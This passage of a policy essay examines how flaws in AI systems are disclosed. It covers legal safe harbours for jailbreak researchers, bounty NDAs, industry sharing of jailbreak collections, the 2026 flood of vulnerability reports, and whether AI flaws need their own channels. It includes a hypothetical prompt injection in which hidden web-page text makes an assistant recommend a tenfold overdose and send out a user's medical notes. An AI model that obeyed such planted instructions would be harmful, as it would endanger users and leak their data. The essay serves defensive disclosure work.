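Protection from bans would probably help most testers more than protection from lawsuits, but it is harder to provide. NIST acknowledges in draft guidance, quoted in disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), that security research and misuse "may not be easily distinguished" without more context. If a developer exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, many criminals would soon make that claim.

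The 2024 paper suggests that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys, so the developer could trace misuse to that organisation and hold it responsible. The University of Michigan already acts as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Advance vetting would suit academics better than hobbyists, who have no institution to vouch for them. The alternative is an independent review after a suspension, which is open to anyone but may come too late to save a study, especially if the developer has changed the model in the meantime.

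### A shared standard

If every company writes its own safe harbour, a researcher whose jailbreak works on five chatbots has to read five policies. In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard text that its customers can adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Customers that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and support researchers if someone else brings a claim.

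The standard covers attempts to bypass safeguards and tests for unintended outputs, so it goes well beyond traditional security. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, an organisation should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should consult best practices. HackerOne does not name an arbitrator, so a researcher could have to argue about best practices with the company's lawyers.

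HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but each customer has to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version doesn't change which products a programme covers, so a company could display the AI badge while leaving its chatbot out of scope. Researchers therefore need to check both the badge and the scope.

The protection applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts the standard, but its customer-service assistant runs on another company's model. A researcher who sends jailbreaks to the assistant also sends them to that model. The bank can promise not to sue and can speak up for the researcher, but it cannot waive the rights of the model's developer or of a customer whose data appears in an answer.

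The security bounty run by GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers a partial solution. GitHub may pass details of a report to an affected third party, without identifying the researcher, but only after the third party commits not to take legal action. Applied to AI, this rule would protect researchers well but put users at some risk, because a developer would not get the warning until its lawyers agreed, which could take weeks or never happen.

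### What only the law can do

Neither a company nor HackerOne can bind a prosecutor. A company's statement that it authorised a test should help a defendant, because computer-misuse charges usually depend on a lack of authorisation. But the statement doesn't help if the material a model generates is itself illegal. As disclose.io notes, the Justice Department's policy expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a researcher has to trust prosecutors to follow it and the department to keep it.

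A statute could bind both prosecutors and companies. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) observe in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress has encouraged protections for security research but not yet for research on AI safety. Legislators have shown little interest since. disclose.io reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI, four of them now law, and found no safe harbour for security researchers who use AI models in their work. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, had no provision on security research either. disclose.io infers that some of these measures may encourage developers to block more requests that resemble an attack, because they require developers to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, though the bills do not require such blocking.

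The DMCA offers a slower route. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters of new exemptions until 7 December 2026 to submit their first evidence. Exemptions last three years, and those from this round would begin in October 2027. The Office plans to renew the existing exemptions, except one on repairing medical devices. Even a generous new exemption would not affect the CFAA or a company's power to close accounts.

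A narrow exemption could also make research it doesn't cover look illegal. In 2024 the Copyright Office worried that exempting AI research from section 1201 would imply that similar, unexempted activities were illegal when they probably weren't. A statute that protects only certain tests or only people at universities carries the same risk.

| Remedy | Whom it binds | Effect on account bans | Who could still act against the researcher |
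|---|---|---|---|
| One company's safe harbour | That company | None, unless the company also promises not to suspend researchers | Other companies, affected users and prosecutors |
| HackerOne's AI standard | Companies that adopt it, for systems they own or control | Limited exemptions from terms of service | Other companies, affected users and prosecutors |
| New US statute | Companies and prosecutors, within its terms | None, unless it requires companies to keep researchers' accounts open | Foreign prosecutors, and anyone with a claim under a law it leaves unchanged |

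### The right to publish

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure normally ends in publication, but the private bounties for universal jailbreaks restrict what researchers can publish. Participants in Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but Anthropic says they may not disclose any "jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". OpenAI's terms for its April 2026 biology bounty were just as strict: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI kept the NDA requirement when it turned that bounty into a continuing programme in July.

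Neither wording sets an end date for confidentiality. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them, so it can announce a finding that the finder is not allowed to discuss. The reward may be fair compensation for a professional bounty hunter, but it is worth less to a doctoral student who needs publications to get a job.

Anthropic gives researchers more freedom to publish ordinary security bugs. In its responsible disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quotes it, the company supports "researchers’ right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover" and asks only to coordinate the timing. A researcher can therefore expect to write eventually about a badly configured server at Anthropic, but may never be able to write about a universal jailbreak found through the private programme.

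Researchers who refuse to sign remain free to publish, but they give up the programme's reward and access, and risk a ban if they test through an ordinary account. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty isn't much of an alternative, because it excludes jailbreaks and refers interested people to the private campaigns. The companies also choose whom to admit. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improved access to its programmes, and that some applicants elsewhere never heard back. That was hearsay about earlier schemes, but any invitation-only programme is open to suspicions of favouritism.

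Confidentiality terms can also stop researchers from warning others about a flaw. If a participant in Anthropic's programme finds that a jailbreak works on ChatGPT as well as Claude, the terms, read literally, would forbid them from telling OpenAI or CERT/CC without Anthropic's consent.

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Fixes for jailbreaks are often only partial, so attackers can adapt a published example, and waiting 90 days may not make publication much safer. In biology, the answers to test questions could help somebody make a weapon, and even the questions alone show which steps experts consider difficult. Details of the classifiers would also help attackers, who could practise against a copy.

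Researchers reply that secrecy has drawbacks too. If only the developer and the finder know about a jailbreak, nobody else can check the repair or test other models for the same weakness. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue that too much caution about sharing leaves research isolated and harder to reproduce, and that published attacks have helped companies find flaws before they caused major harm. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets call for applying software security's "default to disclosure" approach to AI. Their employer, HackerOne, also runs Anthropic's programme, where the default is not to disclose.

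Researchers can publish part of a finding and withhold the rest. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, which tested its jailbreaks on ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Bard, describes its method but shortens most of the harmful answers, with four complete ones in an appendix. For a biological jailbreak, a finder could publish much less: the general type of technique, and dated test results like those suggested earlier for a centre. Other researchers couldn't reproduce the result from this, but customers and rival developers would know what to look for. Permanent secrecy is much easier to justify for instructions on making a pathogen than for the bare fact that a jailbreak existed and the developer has dealt with it.

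### What a centre could add, and what it could not

A dedicated disclosure centre could protect a researcher's identity better than most existing channels, few of which accept anonymous reports. It could learn the researcher's name, keep it from the developers and pass messages between them. GitHub already requires written permission before sharing identifying information with a third party, and the centre could adopt the same rule.

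Keeping the researcher's name from the developer would work well for a model that the researcher downloaded and tested at home. It would be less reliable for a hosted chatbot, because the developer can search its logs for the prompt in the report and find the account that sent it. The centre could repeat the test from its own account and report only those results, but the researcher's original attempts would still be in the logs. A court could also order the centre to reveal the name.

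Credit is easier to provide. A flaw in a hosted model often gets no CVE ID, so its finder may have no public record to cite. The centre could give each accepted report a public number and date, add the finder's name if they agreed, and keep the dangerous details sealed. This would particularly help academics, who could show they were first without rushing to publish the technique. If several people reported the same jailbreak, the dates would also settle who should get the credit, provided someone had checked that the reports described the same flaw.

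The centre could also hear appeals. The independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed would decide whether a developer was right to reject a report. Researchers also need a way to settle two other disputes: whether their work was in good faith, and whether a developer should restore a suspended account. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that only three of the seven companies (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney) had an appeals process for account enforcement, and they wanted independent reviewers to take part. A centre that had already examined the report would be well placed to review such appeals. It could, for example, confirm that a researcher had sent 300 dangerous prompts to measure a success rate, and had stopped once it was measured.

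The centre's decision would bind a developer only if the developer had agreed beforehand. Otherwise, the centre could publish its opinion but couldn't reopen an account. It also couldn't authorise anyone to test a company's systems, waive the claims of users whose data a test exposed, or promise that researchers wouldn't be prosecuted. It couldn't release researchers from contracts they had already signed, so a participant in one of the private bounties would need the developer's permission before sending the centre anything.

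## What would separate channels change for developers?

When a developer receives a report about an AI system, it has to work out what kind of problem the report describes and who can judge it. An ordinary software company can send nearly every flaw report to its security team, but an AI developer may also need privacy lawyers, customer support and people who study the model's behaviour. It then has to decide whether to tell competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

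### Inside the company

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about a medicine. Hidden instructions on the page cause the assistant to recommend ten times the safe dose and send the user's medical notes to an outside address. The user notices only the unsafe dose and reports "dangerous medical advice".

A safety specialist would ask how often the assistant gives this advice, whether it does so without the hidden text, and how harmful the dose is. Answering these questions would take repeated trials and probably a pharmacist's help. A security engineer would ask who wrote the hidden text, what the assistant had permission to do, and where the notes went. The engineer could search the logs and perhaps stop the leak the same day by removing the assistant's permission to send data. Changing the model would take longer. If only the safety specialist sees the report, the company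 may correct the dose without noticing that the notes were stolen.

Developers asked Longpre and colleagues for reports they could route to separate teams for security, privacy, safety, safeguards and user support. Bug bounty platforms told the researchers that judging AI flaws can require different kinds of expertise.

Whoever gets the report must then reproduce the problem, which is hard if the reporter has named only the company. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which has several model families and versions, offers modes such as extended thinking, and can also be used through other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. Each product may add its own instructions and filters, so a flaw may appear in one product but not another.

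Suppose a developer offers four models in two modes through three access routes, for a total of 24 combinations. Trying a prompt 100 times in each takes 2,400 attempts, but only 100 are needed if the report names the model, mode and route. The access route also affects who can fix the flaw. If the flaw occurs only in Cursor, Cursor's maker may have to change its product.

### One queue or two

AI developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and Longpre and colleagues found that this confuses people. Suppose a developer gets 100 reports a month and 20 arrive at the wrong address. If staff need half an hour to recognise and forward each one, they spend ten hours a month on misdirected reports, which also have to wait in two queues. With a single address, sorting all 100 reports at five minutes each would take a little over eight hours. Staff would spend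 about the same amount of time, but reporters would no longer have to guess which address to use. OpenAI gets some of this benefit by moving reports between its two bounties.

It is harder to decide whether the teams behind that address should be separate. Suppose the security and safety teams can each assess 60 reports a month, and they receive 90 security reports and 20 safety reports. Together they could assess all 110. But if neither can do the other's work, the security backlog grows by 30 reports a month while the safety team could take another 40.

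If all staff worked through one queue in order of arrival, safety reports would wait behind any surge of software bugs. A developer that expects such surges has a good reason to reserve some staff for safety, even if those staff are sometimes idle.

In a company with five employees, the same person reads everything, so a second channel would give that person another inbox. Longpre and colleagues also warn that machine-readable reports may favour large organisations, which can afford to connect their systems to receive them. A small developer would probably gain more from a coordinator that checks reports before forwarding them.

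### Why rivals seldom hear about a shared flaw

A developer that confirms a jailbreak has little commercial reason to warn its competitors. The warning takes staff time and reveals a weakness in its own model, while the competitors get most of the benefit. Longpre and colleagues cite these competitive incentives to explain why a report to one developer may leave other systems vulnerable.

A written warning could also expose a developer to liability. It shows when the company learned of the flaw, and a plaintiff could use it in court if somebody was harmed before the company fixed the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body for the largest AI developers, argues that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum also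 warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report to a regulator.

Antitrust law adds to the lawyers' caution because it restricts what competitors may agree to. Two developers discussing a jailbreak might end up agreeing to delay a product or withdraw a feature, which a regulator could treat as collusion. A conversation limited to the attack and the defences against it is much less risky. The 2015 information-sharing act offers some antitrust protection, but it is about to expire and may not cover jailbreaks.

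### The agreement among six companies

The Frontier Model Forum shows that rivals can overcome these obstacles. All its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent the previous year defining the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

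The agreement covers information about flaws in advanced models, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives this information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or preparing for incidents. This should make it easier for a company to share a jailbreak without helping a rival build a better product. The agreement also gives lawyers a defined set of topics to limit discussions to.

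The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that its member companies have exchanged security vulnerabilities and whole collections of jailbreaks. The Forum credits these exchanges with concrete improvements at the companies but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies share most of what they find or a small selection. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of sharing between competitors, though confidential exchanges would be hard to detect.

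The Forum's membership leaves some gaps. CERT/CC's 2025 notice about two shared jailbreaks listed products from eight companies. Five belong to the Forum, but DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X do not. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

Reciprocity may explain why the sharing arrangement began with a small group. Suppose each of the six members discovers ten transferable jailbreaks a year and shares them all. Each gives ten and receives 50. A small developer that finds one a year would give one and receive 60. Users would be safer if it joined, but the existing members would gain little, and one more company could leak their findings.

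The scope is also deliberately narrow. A jailbreak that yields instructions for a nerve agent clearly qualifies, but a hiring model that marks down older applicants does not appear to fit any of the three categories. Researchers also cannot report flaws to the exchange directly, so they have to tell a member and hope it passes the report on.

### The flood of 2026

Developers have to make these decisions while their security staff face a sharp rise in reports about ordinary software. In April, Jerry Gamblin, a specialist in vulnerability data, forecast 70,135 new CVE records for 2026, compared with 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities had already passed 100,000 on 13 November.

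Those are confirmed, published flaws. Staff who handle reports also have to read the ones that turn out to be wrong. More than 700 people registered for the CVE Program's forum on 30 July, which polled participants about this work. About half of the participants were involved in receiving and checking reports, and triage emerged as the main bottleneck.

Participants described duplicates, false positives and long reports in which the useful details were hard to find. Obvious nonsense had become rarer, but incorrect reports now often looked professional, so staff could no longer reject them at a glance. Some reports cited files or functions that did not exist. Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom said that a company may find a flaw itself and then receive reports of it from outsiders months later.

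AI also helped with some tasks, such as drafting CVE records and reproducing problems. Researchers were generally positive about automation, but open-source maintainers tended to say it had done little to reduce their manual work. Several participants mentioned burnout. A minority had noticed no meaningful change. The poll probably overstates the average burden, because people with a problem are more likely to attend a forum about it. The organisers also treated the poll as a trial run.

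Some bounties have restricted who can report or what they accept. On 1 October, Google stopped taking new reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

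Google may still accept certain reports through its cloud bounty, and it directs researchers to a programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Paying for improvements makes sense when flaws are easy to find and few people can fix them. But a researcher who can demonstrate a serious flaw and doesn't know how to fix it has fewer places to report it.

GitHub chose a different restriction. In July, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company now had one public bounty and one private one. A private bounty lets a company give its most careful attention to people it has selected, but it may overlook a good report from a stranger.

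### Gamblin's case against panic

Gamblin told the July forum that the flood of published vulnerabilities, popularly called the "vulnpocalypse", was no catastrophe. He argued that the CVE system exists to name vulnerabilities, so a longer list may only mean that more organisations are finding and documenting them. Few published vulnerabilities need urgent action. He thought talk of an apocalypse pushed executives and security teams into unproductive responses, and he preferred to measure how many flaws attackers exploit and how many flaws vendors fix.

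This is a sensible way for a customer to think about published vulnerabilities. A bank with 10,000 new records to consider can start with the few that attackers are using against software it runs. The argument also holds despite the failure of Gamblin's forecast, because it doesn't depend on the total staying low.

It is less reassuring for the people who do triage, because they can't know whether a report is one of the important few until they have checked it. Ben Edwards, who spoke after Gamblin, pointed out that findings still need human review and coordination before they become CVE records. Invalid reports never appear in the catalogue at all, so its size is a poor guide to how many reports are waiting for review.

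Chris Nims of the bank Capital One described shortening the queue by fixing problems without first debating their importance. Engineers can spend longer arguing over whether attackers could exploit a bug than it would take to fix it. About 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes after human review. This approach would work badly for jailbreaks, because an unnecessary filter on a chatbot may block thousands of legitimate questions, while an unnecessary software patch usually does little damage if it passes the tests.

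### How the software channels are adapting

The CVE Program wants large AI companies to do more of the checking when their tools find bugs in other people's software. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which these companies could assign CVE IDs to the bugs they find. CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik had called in April for AI companies to be better represented in the programme.

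A participating company must supply reproducible evidence, check for duplicates and have a person validate each finding. It should also propose a fix where feasible. It must not assign an ID if the product's supplier is already a CNA. Otherwise, it must contact the supplier, who may choose another CNA. If no other CNA has assigned and published the ID within 72 hours, the company can do so itself.

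Three days is very short for a volunteer who maintains a project at weekends. Under the pilot, companies should also notify maintainers before disclosure and minimise the time users are exposed to an unfixed flaw, so the deadline may be meant only to determine who assigns the ID. Stating this explicitly and setting a separate minimum embargo would be safer.

OpenAI applies a similar principle in a programme for open-source projects that it launched in June. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), it explains that security engineers review the findings of its models before maintainers see them. In October it added a plan for critical flaws in widely used software, based on two months of work on flaws in PHP, a language that runs a large share of websites. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

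1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, write a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get early notice so that they can prepare, for example by adapting the fix to older versions.
3. Governments join the response.
4. The maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

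An organisation gets early notice depending on whether it protects others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. The maintainers make the final decision, and each recipient gets only the details it needs. These criteria could help an AI disclosure centre decide which of a model's business customers should hear about a jailbreak early, which the existing proposals don't explain. A company that filters traffic for thousands of chatbots would be told before a shop that runs one. But a jailbreak that works on five rival models has no single maintainer to make the final decision.

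The PHP case also shows how difficult the last step is. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes the discovery process as a model of cooperation in some ways, but reports that it broke down when the patches were due for release. Companies around the world had to scramble, and many websites went offline as a precaution. Secrecy becomes harder with each stage of the plan. Even if each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking, telling 100 of them makes at least one leak about 63% likely. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to weigh this risk against the benefits of wider notice, and on how long embargoes should last.

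Waiting is risky too. The security company Wiz found both PHP flaws independently, so an attacker with a good model might have done the same.

### Would an AI-only queue escape the flood?

A queue that accepts only reports of flaws in AI systems would keep out reports about PHP or Go. Some forum participants instead described special queues for reports that people submit using AI. That protects the human-written reports, but somebody still has to read the rest, and telling the two kinds apart is getting harder.

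An AI-only queue would probably receive few reports at first, then its own flood of them once it paid well. Automated submitters can produce jailbreak reports even more easily than software reports, because a language model can rewrite one working prompt in a thousand ways. Unlike a report about a function that doesn't exist, each version may be genuine, but the developer learns almost nothing from them after the first.

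Developers do have better tools for checking these reports. If a jailbreak report includes the prompt, the model and the settings, software can run the prompt 100 times and reject the report if the jailbreak never works. For a hosted model, the developer can also check its logs to confirm that the conversation took place. At the July forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented a similar filter for software reports, which checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist before a maintainer reads it.

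Automatic checks would remove many invented jailbreaks with little effort, but they would work less well for other AI flaws. A program can't easily decide whether a hiring model treats older applicants unfairly, because that depends on which applicants the tester compared and what counts as fair. A developer also can't find a log of a conversation with a model that somebody downloaded and ran at home. An AI-only queue might therefore handle jailbreaks well and still build up a backlog of the harm reports that security channels already turn away.

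### What entry rules would cost newcomers

Several speakers at the forum wanted proof before submission, such as a working demonstration. For a jailbreak, this could mean 100 recorded attempts with a stated success rate. The rule would discourage people from forwarding a model's claims without checking them, but an honest user who saw one alarming answer might not be able to repeat it, and might lose their account for trying. A channel's operators could reduce this burden by asking only for a session link and running the trials themselves.

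Screening reporters by reputation takes less work for the developer. A programme might read reports from people with several accepted findings first, or admit only those people. Newcomers would then need accepted reports before anyone would read their reports. The rule would also favour professional bounty hunters over the doctors, teachers and job applicants who are most likely to notice harm in their own fields.

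A refundable deposit would make mass submission expensive. Suppose 1% of an automated submitter's reports are valid and each valid one earns $500. The submitter earns an average of $5 per report, so losing a deposit of slightly more than $5 on each invalid report would make mass submission unprofitable. For a $7,500 reward, the deposit would have to exceed about $76 (0.01 × 7,500 ÷ 0.99).

With a $76 deposit, an honest newcomer whose reports are valid 40% of the time would still come out well ahead on average. But they would be more likely than not to lose the deposit on their first report, which is a serious deterrent for a student and a worse one for someone in a poor country. Triage mistakes would also become more costly. Under a rule that requires five successes in ten attempts, nearly two-fifths of people whose attack works exactly half the time would lose a deposit they deserved to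 get back. A deposit would also be hard to justify in a channel that pays no reward.

Limiting how many reports a newcomer can have open would be fairer. Each new account might have one report under review at a time, with a higher limit after the first valid finding. This would not hold back most ordinary users, because they have only one flaw to report. But an automated submitter could open hundreds of accounts, so the channel would need to verify identities, and people who wanted to stay anonymous would need a trusted coordinator to submit for them.

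## Would separate channels fragment coordination?

Inside one company, staff can forward a misdirected report within a day. Two organisations, one for software flaws and one for AI flaws, would first have to agree on formats, confidentiality and publication dates, and work on a flaw that needed both could stall. Opponents of separation think the benefit of specialist attention does not justify these problems. Supporters reply that the existing security system rejects many AI reports, so there is often no coordination for separate channels to disrupt.

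### The case for one system

Lai and Spring set out CISA's position in the 2023 post *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. Like Dempsey and Grotto, they treated AI as a type of software that established security practice should cover, and they called on AI developers to adopt identifiers such as CVE IDs. Spring had led the 2020 thought experiment that made no recommendation on CVE IDs for machine learning. The CISA post is much firmer, although it doesn't specify which model flaws should qualify for an identifier.

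Many flaws are partly in the model and partly in the application around it. AVID, which assigns its own identifiers to AI flaws, lists a prompt injection in the tool GPT Academic that let an attacker run code remotely. An AI researcher might report this as a model following the wrong instructions, while a security engineer might report it as a program running untrusted code.

If those two reports went to different coordinators, one coordinator could publish after 45 days and reveal a prompt that still works on the model, while the other was giving the model's developer 90 days. A single coordinator could set one publication date for both companies.

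Another reason to keep one system is that defenders' tools already use it. Kent Landfield of the CVE Foundation, a group that members of the CVE Board set up in 2025, told MeriTalk that security staff rely on CVE identifiers every day, in everything from scanning tools to incident response. A bank's scanner would not recognise an AI centre's identifiers until the scanner's vendor added support for them. Palo Alto Networks argues that building on the existing infrastructure is the fastest way to get new AI standards into use. The company sells security products, which gives it an interest in the outcome but also direct experience of what customers adopt.

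Few people can both reproduce an attack on a model and negotiate an embargo among rival companies, so a new centre would probably recruit some of them from CERT/CC. Critics of Gold Eagle already considered CERT/CC short of analysts.

### The case for separate channels

CISA's premise that AI is software implies that ordinary bugs in AI products belong in the CVE system, but not that everything that can go wrong with AI is a security vulnerability. A spreadsheet is also software, but nobody would request a CVE ID for an unfair bonus formula that an accountant wrote in it. A hiring model that marks down older applicants is more like that formula than like a memory error.

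The CVE Program could widen its definition to include such harms, but security teams with deadlines for fixing listed vulnerabilities would then have to deal with biased models, which they couldn't fix by installing an update and might not be qualified to judge.

Lai and Spring acknowledge that AI has some distinct assurance problems, such as manipulated images that hide an object from a security camera. They consider these problems important mainly when the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who can break into the camera's software doesn't need to fool the model. This argument is good for cameras but much weaker for jailbreaks, because typing a prompt to get nerve-agent instructions from a chatbot is far easier than breaking into the developer's servers. It doesn't apply to the hiring model, because nobody is attacking it.

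Specialists may also judge reports of AI vulnerabilities better, because they already know to ask how often an attack succeeds and whether it still works when the prompt is paraphrased. A security analyst can learn to ask these questions, but may not have time during a surge of software bugs.

Finally, some people don't report AI flaws to security bodies because they have never heard of those bodies. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers knew even less about CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than about developers' own reporting channels. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported, according to Carnegie Mellon University. A body with "AI" in its name might lead people to report some of them.

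### How each side can answer the other

Supporters of integration can point out that assessing a report often takes expertise outside AI. A chemist has to check a nerve-agent recipe, and an employment specialist has to judge whether a comparison of job applicants is fair. An AI centre staffed by jailbreak experts would need to consult the same outside specialists as CERT/CC. This argument is strong on questions of harm but weaker on testing methods, where people who work with models every day have an advantage. However, those people could also work inside an existing coordinator.

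A specialist body may also turn reports away. AVID used to cover all AI models and systems but now concentrates on general-purpose AI, including the applications and agents developers build with it. A hiring tool built on a chatbot could still qualify, while an older statistical model that discriminates in the same way might not. A separate channel with that scope would not help applicants harmed by the older model.

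Supporters of separation reasonably reply that scanners do little for someone using a hosted chatbot and less for a job applicant whose CV an unfair model has rejected, so a separate identifier would lose little compatibility in these cases. For flaws that do affect installed software, an AI centre could ask a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for an ID or become one itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI foundation has become a CNA, with what TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls* calls a narrow initial scope.

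Advocates of separate channels have no equally good answer for flaws that are partly in the model and partly in the application. Two bodies can promise to refer cases to each other, but whoever reads the report first has to notice that the case needs a referral.

Most of the experts at a 2022 workshop run by CSET and Stanford endorsed experiments with extending existing security processes to AI. They also recommended that researchers who study attacks on AI consult people working on bias and robustness. Because the workshop compared AI vulnerabilities with software vulnerabilities, it attracted many people from security, and its findings are less informative about harms that don't involve an attacker. Still, following its advice to bring other specialists into a shared process would address much of the case for separate channels.

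### Two illustrations

The number of channels may matter less than whether they use the same format. If the 12 reporting systems in FLARE-AI's survey each kept their own format, exchanging reports would require a two-way mapping between every pair, or 66 in total. With a common format, they would need only 12 mappings, one for each system. Adding a disclosure centre as a thirteenth system would require one more mapping with a common format, compared with 12 more without it.

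The figure of 66 exaggerates the practical problem, because some pairs would rarely exchange anything. The figure of 12 does not account for the information that a common format can lose. Longpre and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database uses an existing classification of harms, while AIAAIC and the OECD each developed their own. If one list has a single category for discrimination and another separates age, sex and race, software can merge the detailed categories into the general one but cannot recover them from it.

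In the second illustration, specialist triage saves three days on every report, but a report sent first to the wrong organisation loses ten. The average gain is three days minus ten days times the share of misrouted reports, so separation breaks even when 30% are misrouted. The last column shows the result if the two organisations could transfer a case in two days.

| Share of reports misrouted | Average effect if misrouting costs ten days | Average effect if misrouting costs two days |
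|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 day gained | 2.6 days gained |
| 40% | 1 day lost | 2.2 days gained |

All these numbers are invented, and there seem to be no published measurements to replace them. With these numbers, a fast handover seems to matter more than perfect sorting, because a two-day transfer would let separation save time even if every report went to the wrong place first.

Averages also don't show which reports get delayed. Misrouting is probably most common for flaws like the one in GPT Academic, where an attacker can do serious damage while two organisations decide who is responsible. But a fair comparison also has to include the reports that a unified system rejects as out of scope, because a ten-day delay is better than a rejection.

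### Separate scores and identifiers

Some security specialists have already built AI-specific alternatives to CVSS scores and CVE IDs. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, hosts the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The project released version 0.8 on 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The system is for AI agents, and its ten core risks include misuse of tools, manipulation of an agent's memory and failures that spread from one agent to another.

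AIVSS starts with a CVSS score. The scorer then rates ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, memory and tool use, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and sums the ratings to get a second score out of 10. The formula in *Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) Records* averages the two scores, then multiplies the result by one factor for how mature the threat is and another for existing protections.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, uses the same formula, taken from an earlier version of AIVSS. In one example, a merchant feeds a shopping agent misleading information before the user approves a purchase. The attack has a CVSS score of 8.3 and an agent score of 6.5. The threat factor is 0.97 because nobody had yet used the attack outside a test. With no protections in place, the final score is (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2.

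The averaging is a serious weakness. OWASP says an agent's features amplify the underlying risk, but in this example they lowered the score. A critical bug with a CVSS score of 9.8 would drop to 6.7, or medium, in an agent with a score of 4. A company that fixes critical bugs first would then respond more slowly because the product contained an agent. Averaging also pushes scores towards the middle. Of the 45 AVE records, 40 are medium, three are high, two are low and none is critical, so the scores are little help in deciding what to fix first.

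People can at least apply the method consistently. In *Beyond the Mandate*, eight independent raters assessed threats to the payment protocol, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original rater's. The raters had clear instructions and two practice examples, and the bands are wide, which probably made agreement easier. Agreement also doesn't show that the formula behind the ratings is sensible.

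AIVSS would do almost nothing to address the harms that security channels exclude, because it requires a CVSS score. A biased hiring model that exposes no data and keeps working normally would have a CVSS score of zero or close to it. Supporters of separation therefore can't rely on AIVSS for their best argument, which is about these harms.

The AVE project also offers identifiers for flaws in agents, their plug-ins and related components. Each AVE record covers a class of attack, so AVE is closer to the CWE list of weaknesses than to the CVE catalogue. A developer could use an AVE number to recognise a familiar type of attack, but a customer couldn't use it to learn that version 3 of a particular product is vulnerable. AVE and CVE could therefore coexist, with a CVE record citing an AVE number as it would a CWE entry.

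AVID's identifiers overlap more with CVE IDs because its database includes individual flaws in named products. Besides the GPT Academic case, it lists an authorisation bypass in Lunary, a platform for developers of AI applications. This is an ordinary security flaw that could also qualify for a CVE ID. Giving one flaw two identifiers does little harm if each record cites the other. Otherwise, a customer may count the flaw twice or miss a correction made to only one record.

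Spring and colleagues suggested that distinct machine-learning algorithms should have distinct IDs even when they share a type of flaw. By analogy, a jailbreak that works on five rival models would need five IDs, one for each developer to update, plus a shared reference that connects them. An existing catalogue or a new one could provide that reference.

### How reliable is the existing system?

The case for integration assumes that the CVE system will keep working, but the system nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE runs the catalogue under a $57.8 million contract with CISA that was due to expire on 16 April. CISA extended it for 11 months that day, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025).

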